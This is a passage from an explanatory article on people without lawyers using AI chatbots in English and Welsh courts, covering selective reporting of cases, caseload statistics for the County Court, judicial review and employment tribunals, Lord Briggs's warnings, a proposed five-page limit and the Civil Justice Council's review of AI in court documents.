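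The database also leaves out most of what happens in court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. A false citation does not appear if nobody notices it or if a judge only mentions it aloud. Only 5% of Lee's entries come from the County Court, probably because it publishes few of its decisions.

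### Why the stories are a poor sample

The cases in the table are not a sound basis for estimating the chance of winning with AI, because reporters choose wins for their novelty and losses for their embarrassment. An ordinary claimant who used ChatGPT to tidy up a letter does not make the news, whether they won, lost or settled. No official figures show how many people use AI in their civil claims.

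Suppose that 1,000 claimants used chatbots and 600 of them won. If newspapers and law firms wrote about one win in 200 and one loss in 50, the public would hear of three wins and eight losses. Readers would think that most AI users lose, although 60% won. With different reporting habits, the same 1,000 cases could just as easily make readers think that AI users always win.

The people who publicise these cases also have something to sell. Garfield says its customers have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim started. The service seems to get results for some people, but these totals don't show how many customers lost, gave up or would have been paid after an ordinary letter. Solicitors who defeat a litigant in person have the opposite incentive, because publicising those cases encourages people to hire a solicitor.

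*The New Pro Se* (2026), a larger study of American federal courts, avoids some of these problems by using court records. It looked for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, and found no evidence that AI had improved the win rates of people without lawyers. Courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints that seemed to be AI-written, and those cases tended to end at an earlier stage.

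This is better evidence than a collection of news stories, but it does not show that AI made anyone lose. Some of these people might never have sued without a chatbot, and their claims may have been weaker from the start. The method is also more likely to detect someone who files a chatbot's text unchanged than someone who rewrites it. A claimant like Hopkins, who used AI largely to organise evidence, might not be counted as an AI user. TechSpot reports that researchers flagged more than 18% of the 2026 complaints in an American sample as likely to contain AI-generated text. The share of people who used AI in some way is probably higher.

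A controlled experiment could separate the effect of the AI from the strength of the claim. Researchers would give people without legal training the same dispute, let a randomly chosen half use a chatbot, and have lawyers mark their work without knowing who had used it. Random selection should make the two groups similar in every other way. An experiment with real claims could compare who won, though it would be difficult to stop the other group from using a free chatbot at home.

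In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota compared the work of 60 law students with and without OpenAI's GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Law students know what a good answer looks like, so the result may not apply to the public. People without legal training might gain more because they start with less knowledge, or they might fail to notice when an answer is wrong.

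The closest evidence on lay people comes from medicine. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the public written descriptions of symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. AI models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in little more than a third of cases at best, and did no better than people who used their usual sources. Those using the models often left out important details or did not follow good suggestions.

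The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones are better at asking for missing information. But a legal dispute poses a similar difficulty, because the chatbot depends on what the user tells it and the user has to recognise which parts of the answer matter. Hopkins and Baker had technical experience and knew their own disputes in detail, so they were much better placed than most people to get a good answer and use it.

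## What AI-assisted claims do to the courts

Hopkins told Rose that he expects many people to do what he did, and that the courts need to be properly digitised. Lord Briggs, the Supreme Court judge who reviewed the civil courts in 2016, had made the same prediction two months before Hopkins's hearing. In his speech *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), he warned an Oxford conference of a "tsunami" of small and moderate claims by people without lawyers. Several courts have since reported sharp increases in claims, but there is little evidence so far that AI is the main cause.

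### Lord Briggs's argument

Briggs says that someone with a grievance and reasonable computer skills can describe what happened in whatever order it comes to mind, and a chatbot will turn this into particulars of claim, the document that sets out the facts and legal basis of a case. A lawyer would write a better one, and the chatbot's may contain mistakes and invented cases, but it is good enough to get the person into court. Chatbots also give free legal advice, which Briggs says he has tried. The claimant pays only the court fee and perhaps a small subscription.

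He therefore expects many more claims. These would improve access to justice only if the courts could decide them within a reasonable time. A chatbot may draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer just to read and respond to it.

The civil courts could once have paid for extra judges themselves. Ten years ago they made an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, so more claims meant more income. The pandemic wiped out the surplus, and it has not returned. Taxpayers would now have to fund any new judges, and Briggs thinks the criminal courts, with their much worse backlog, will get the money first. He also rules out raising court fees to discourage claims. In the 2017 Unison case, the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims.

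That leaves longer queues or AI in the courts, and Briggs considers AI inevitable. AI can summarise documents, do early legal research and help manage cases. But a judge would still have to decide each case, so Briggs doubts that this help would be nearly enough. Much bigger savings would require AI to make the decisions.

Briggs thinks the public and taxpayers, not judges, should decide whether machines should judge, which he calls a "democratic question". He guesses that most people would let a machine settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle from eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home or contact with their children. Hopkins's claim was closer to the kettle dispute. A machine could probably have worked out from the documents that he did not owe £1,091 for a dead meter, but deciding what three years of distress were worth calls for the kind of fairness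 that Briggs thinks people are better at.

He also worries about cases where a machine plans the decision and writes the first draft, and the judge only approves it. Litigants might think they were getting a human decision when they were not, and judges who mainly reviewed drafts might lose their skills. Brazil, which has a backlog of about 80 million cases, has already had to make rules for judges' use of AI. Its judges must train before they use AI, and are personally responsible for the results if they use their own subscription instead of the court's tools. They can choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use.

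The judges of England and Wales have answered Briggs's question for now. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, commits them to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, who became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, on 1 November, thinks that letting AI decide cases would need legislation, which would put the question to Parliament, according to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026).

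Briggs's prediction depends on people turning their drafts into contested cases, and drafting is only part of the work. Even with AI, Hopkins spent at least a hundred hours on the dispute, which would put many people off. A good chatbot may also discourage a user from making a weak claim, as Claude Fable would apparently have done with Hopkins's £250 claim for his credit score.

On the other hand, AI could strain the courts by making documents longer, even if the number of claims does not rise. The County Court held about 12,000 trials between April and June 2026. An extra half-hour of reading for each would take 6,000 hours, which is the full-time work of about 16 judges over those three months at six hours a day.

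### The county court figures

The table gives the main changes between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with the explanations people have offered for them.

| What was counted | April to June 2026 | Change in a year | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New County Court claims | 571,250 | Up 11% | Private parking claims, according to the Ministry of Justice |
| Median wait for a small claims trial | 41 weeks | Up 0.7 weeks | None |
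| Judicial review applications | 1,328 | Up 42% | AI, a senior judge suspects; the Law Society points to education, housing and homelessness |
| Employment tribunal claims by individuals | Not reported here as a total | Up 28% | Judges have only anecdotes about AI, and these concern complexity |

The County Court's record quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect on the courts. Legal Futures reports that the ministry thought claims over parking on private land had probably driven the increase. Claims worth less than £500 rose by 21% to 245,000. This rise of about 42,500 from a year earlier made up roughly three-quarters of the overall increase. Parking companies claim in bulk and started doing so without chatbots. The County Court first received more than 500,000 claims in a quarter in early 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT was released.

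AI could have more effect on defendants. A driver like Gorfal, who used ChatGPT to contest a £100 charge, might once have ignored the claim. Defended claims rose by 15% to 82,000, according to the Law Gazette, slightly faster than claims in general. There were about 14.4 defended claims for every 100 new ones, up from 13.9 a year before. Chatbots may have contributed, but such a small change could have many other explanations.

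Judges' workload depends much more on the number of defended claims than on the number of new ones. Of the 368,000 judgments in the quarter, 94% were default judgments, which a claimant can get without a hearing when the defendant does not respond. If chatbots led 2% of those defendants to reply, the courts would have about 7,000 more defended claims each quarter, an increase of more than 8%. This could happen without any rise in new claims, so their number is a poor measure of the pressure Briggs has in mind.

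Waiting times do not yet show a surge in claims either. The median wait for a small claims trial was 3.4 weeks longer than in the previous quarter but almost the same as a year earlier. For larger claims, it fell by 6.1 weeks over the year. The number of trials fell by 10%. But these figures lag behind new claims, because at the median wait, someone who started a small claim in June 2026 will not get a trial until spring 2027.

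### Judicial review

The best statistical evidence for an AI effect comes from judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be 5,260. They describe this as a 36% increase on 2025, but their counts give 44%.

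The biggest change is in cases that are neither criminal nor about immigration, such as disputes over planning, housing and social security. There were 1,670 of these in six months, against 2,204 in all of 2025. The rise is unusually fast, but Guy and Tomlinson point out that such cases regularly exceeded 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s, so the level is not extraordinary.

Mr Justice Chamberlain, who is in charge of the Administrative Court, which hears these cases, told a meeting in June that the court had received about 5,500 claims in a year, up from just under 4,000. This is higher than the ministry's total, probably because the court also hears other kinds of case. The court "suspects" that the increase comes from litigants in person using AI to file claims, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Admin Court User Group Meeting Minutes* (2026).

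He is well placed to notice such a change, but the minutes record only a suspicion. In Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly* (2026), the president of the Law Society instead attributes the rise to cases about education, housing and homelessness. Both explanations could be right, since a parent whose child has lost a school place may have a real grievance and also use a chatbot to write the claim.

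Guy and Tomlinson suggest a way to test the AI theory. A judicial review needs a judge's permission to go to a full hearing, and the judge refuses if the case is not arguable. If chatbots were helping people without lawyers to bring bad cases, judges should be refusing permission in a larger share of cases.

The early official counts allow a rough version of this test. In Local Government Lawyer's (2026) summary of the figures for October to December 2025, 170 of that quarter's applications had reached the permission stage, and judges had found 21 of them, or 12%, "totally without merit". For April to June 2026, Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026) reports 53 grants of permission and 130 refusals, with 32 cases, or about 17%, found totally without merit. The AI theory predicts a rise, but with numbers this small, a difference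 of five percentage points could easily be chance, and judges had not yet considered most of the applications in either quarter.

Even a clear rise in hopeless cases would not prove that AI was responsible, because more people might be suing without lawyers for other reasons. A better test would compare the success rates of claimants with and without lawyers over several years. If the rate fell only among those without lawyers, and only after chatbots became common, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was responsible.

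Guy and Tomlinson also give a reason to doubt that AI has pushed up judicial review by 40%. They would expect AI to have more effect on complaints systems that cost little or nothing to use than on a demanding procedure like judicial review, so complaints to those systems should have risen by at least as much.

### Employment tribunals and ombudsmen

Employment tribunals, which charge no fee, are a good place to look for an effect of AI. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that they received 28% more claims from individuals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, and that about 70,000 such claims were open at the end of June. Judges there described AI's possible effect on the complexity of claims, not their number, as anecdotal. More redundancies or disputes at work would also increase the number of claims. The 28% rise is consistent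 with an AI effect, but it is smaller than the rise in judicial review, whereas Guy and Tomlinson's reasoning would suggest a larger one.

They report that public service ombudsmen are also receiving more complaints, and that tribunals hearing appeals against official decisions have record backlogs. Most of these bodies are also free to use. But people would also turn to them if public services got worse, so the increases alone do not show what caused them.

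Tomlinson and Meers (2026) note in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that a rising caseload can mean people are getting better access to justice. Hopkins's claim added to the County Court's workload, but he was right, and without it SSE might still be pursuing him for the £1,091. But when claims rise faster than the funding to deal with them, people with good claims wait longer, whether the additional claims are good or bad.

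### How many people use chatbots for legal problems

Estimates of how many people use AI for legal help are rough. In 2025, one in eight people told Which? that they always or often relied on it, but most legal problems never reach a court. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether a shop must give a refund may get the money without going to court.

A 2026 report by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab comes closer to showing what people ask because, as Guy and Tomlinson explain, it draws on real conversations in which people took legal problems to chatbots. These conversations are good evidence of what help people want and what they leave out when they describe a problem. They can't show how many users went on to sue, or whether those who sued would have given up without a chatbot, as Hopkins might have.

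American researchers have looked for AI-generated text in claims. A similar study of English small claims would be harder because the County Court does not put its claim forms online. The ministry could instead ask claimants whether they used AI, what they used it for, and what they would have done without it. The last question matters most because people who would have sued anyway do not add to the number of claims.

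A Cambridge academic's review found that the justice system measures whether AI makes it more efficient, but not whether AI helps people with their legal problems, according to *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026). Without the second measure, a court can see that its caseload has grown but can't tell whether the new claimants are mostly people AI has helped, like Hopkins, or people it has misled.

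### Clearer documents and longer ones

Judges disagree about whether AI makes their work easier. Birss said in autumn 2026 that litigants in person who use AI often explain their cases more clearly and make more relevant points than they would have alone. He thinks that a lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that many of these people would never have seen a lawyer. The Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told lawmakers in June that some judges find documents prepared with AI easier to follow, according to *Justice Carr Says AI Helps Judges Digest Lawyerless Filings* (Austin, 2026).

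The Administrative Court in the north of England has had a worse experience. AI-written documents were adding to the time court lawyers needed to prepare cases and judges needed to decide them, according to minutes of a February meeting (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). By June the court was reporting growing pressure on lawyers, staff and judges, in further minutes (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

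The same minutes suggest that staffing can matter more than AI. The court's Leeds office had gained staff by February. In June, even as the use of AI grew, it was deciding 30% of paper applications within three months, up from 13% but only half its target of 60%.

AI can also make it harder for a judge to know whose argument they are reading. 2 Hare Court (2026), a London barristers' chambers, describes a judicial review, R (Bea), in which a claimant without a lawyer wrote about the "academicity" of the case, meaning whether the outcome still made any practical difference. The judge had first read the word that week, in another case involving a similarly formatted document from another litigant without a lawyer, and was unsure where the written material in Bea had come from. Birss raised a related concern that AI may hide a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A confused letter can alert a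 court that the litigant needs someone else to conduct the case, but a chatbot may remove the confusion.

These opinions are more compatible than they seem. A chatbot can make each paragraph clearer but still produce far too many of them, and one litigant filed a 300-page skeleton argument. The type of case also matters. A small claim often depends on a few events, which a chatbot can put in order. In a judicial review, the claimant has to find a legal error in an official decision, and a chatbot can easily suggest a dozen possible errors, all of which the judge then has to deal with.

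### A five-page limit

To deal with long documents, Birss suggested that litigants in person might be limited to about five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they liked. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits, and he asked why the lower courts have none. "I think there's something to be done there, and I propose to do it," he said. He did not give a date or the wording of a rule, but he was a month away from becoming head of civil justice, which puts him in a good position to pursue it.

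The limit would have applied only to Hopkins's claim and skeleton argument. His bundle of more than 100 pages and his supplemental bundle consisted of evidence, so they would presumably have counted as exhibits, and his cross-examination plan was for his own use. It is not clear whether Birss means five pages for each document or for the whole explanation.

Five pages hold roughly 2,000 to 2,500 words, which would have been enough for Hopkins to cover the dead meter, his messages to SSE, the ombudsman's decision, the debt collectors and the sums he wanted, with page references to the bundle. He would have had less room for legal authorities, but this might have helped him, because a claimant who can cite only three cases has a reason to choose them carefully and fewer to check.

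The harassment claim Hopkins later wished he had made would have been harder to fit into five pages, because he would have had to identify each letter and call and explain why together they were serious enough. He could have listed the incidents in an exhibit and used the five pages for the argument. But this also shows the weakness of a page limit, since a litigant or a chatbot can move almost anything into an exhibit and call it a chronology or a schedule. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit exhibits to existing documents and plain lists, and a judge or court staff would have to enforce it.

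A limit would also not reduce the number of claims, because a litigant can use a chatbot to cut 50 pages to five in a minute. The judge would save reading time, but the five pages could still contain a false citation or a hopeless argument. A limit would still be an easy improvement for judges who mainly complain about length, as in the Administrative Court.

### The Civil Justice Council's review

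The main official review of AI in court documents hardly deals with people like Hopkins. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, decided in January 2025 to examine how legal representatives use AI, according to its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Its *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) explains that the Council later added expert witnesses to the review. It did not add litigants in person, who represent themselves as Hopkins did. A working group led by Birss consulted from February 2026 and published its final report at the end of October.

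*Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (Local Government Lawyer, 2026) reports that the group made 15 recommendations. Lawyers would not have to say whether they had used AI for a claim or a skeleton argument, or which tool, but they would remain responsible for whatever they filed. A new practice direction would set out the existing duties to check AI's work and the penalties for misuse. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the group also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI.

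Witnesses of fact would face a stricter rule. To keep evidence in their own words, they would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Experts could use AI to generate or influence the substance of their evidence but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test it.

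The witness rule would be awkward for litigants in person, who usually both argue their case and give evidence. If it applied to small claims, Hopkins could have used a chatbot to write the argument in his skeleton that SSE knew he was a household customer, but not his account of what he had told SSE or how the debt collectors had affected him. People who describe a dispute to a chatbot and ask for "the court documents" are unlikely to keep argument and evidence apart. The declaration may never be required on the small claims track, where the rules on evidence are relaxed, but a litigant in a larger case would have to know which parts of their documents were evidence.

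Many people who answered the consultation wanted guidance for litigants in person anyway. The group therefore recommended that the Council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency". This is only a recommendation to start work. As Master of the Rolls, Birss chairs the Council, so he now has to take up his own group's recommendation.

Useful guidance could be short. It could tell people to look up every case they cite, keep the facts in their own words, file one document instead of four, and promptly report any mistake they find. Getting the guidance to people before they file is harder, because those who most need it are the least likely to read the court rules. The online claim form would be an obvious place for it.

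The Administrative Court issued a new practice statement on urgent applications around the start of October 2026, warning that their growing number was putting significant pressure on judges and staff, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Administrative Court publishes 2026 judicial review guide* (2026).

### Digital courts

Hopkins wants properly digitised courts, as others have for years. In 2016 Briggs recommended an online court that would help people without lawyers turn a grievance into a claim that the court and the other side could understand. He also recommended a committee to write the court's rules before the technology arrived. The government accepted almost all of this, but Parliament did not create the committee's legal basis until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had not issued any final rules.

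Court officials built online services one at a time, with temporary rules for each. The temporary rules for a filing system introduced in 2015 were "drafted in a hurry", according to Birss, and nobody fixed their errors for almost ten years. A trial of online small claims began in 2017. Briggs says the County Court is still not fully digital, and he does not want the courts to deal with AI in the same piecemeal way.

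The £1.3 billion programme to modernise the courts and tribunals ended in March 2025. The Administrative Justice Council, which advises on tribunals, concluded that the programme had improved tribunals' technology but "fell short of its transformative vision", according to Legal Futures' *Introducing AI "should be next phase of tribunal reform"*. The council wants AI to be the next stage of reform.

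Badly designed court software can be worse than paper. In *Don't be fooled by the civil court statistics* (Legal Futures, 2026), Damian Bradley of Express Solicitors, a firm that acts for injured people, describes a failure of the Damages Claims Portal, an online system for claims by people with lawyers. The portal wrongly listed two applications as trials, which created a deadline for a hearing fee that wasn't due. When nobody paid, the system automatically struck out the whole claim. The firm needed two months to reverse this, and the client lost the original trial date and another six months. Bradley adds that court helpline staff can't see the portal's documents. This is one case, and his firm has an interest in faster payouts, but someone without a lawyer would have had more trouble getting the claim back.

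A good system could have helped Hopkins in modest ways. A shared online file would have recorded exactly when SSE served its late evidence. The system could also have let him upload his documents once and numbered the pages automatically, sparing him one of the jobs he used AI for. But it would not have settled the argument about his letter before action, because he sent that before there was a court case, or got him a judge any sooner.

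Easier filing would also bring in more claims, so Hopkins's two points conflict unless the system reduces the work for judges. Briggs's original plan tried to do this by guiding people through questions that produced a short, orderly claim. Chatbots now do the drafting outside the court's control, and the result can be any length. An online form with a word limit and separate boxes for facts, law and money would restore some of that control, and could enforce Birss's five-page limit automatically.

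The first pilots under the new Online Procedure Rules began in late September 2026, ten years after Briggs's report. According to *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* (Hilborne, 2026), three county courts are testing digital possession claims, in which a landlord or lender seeks to recover a property. The pilots do not cover claims like Hopkins's.
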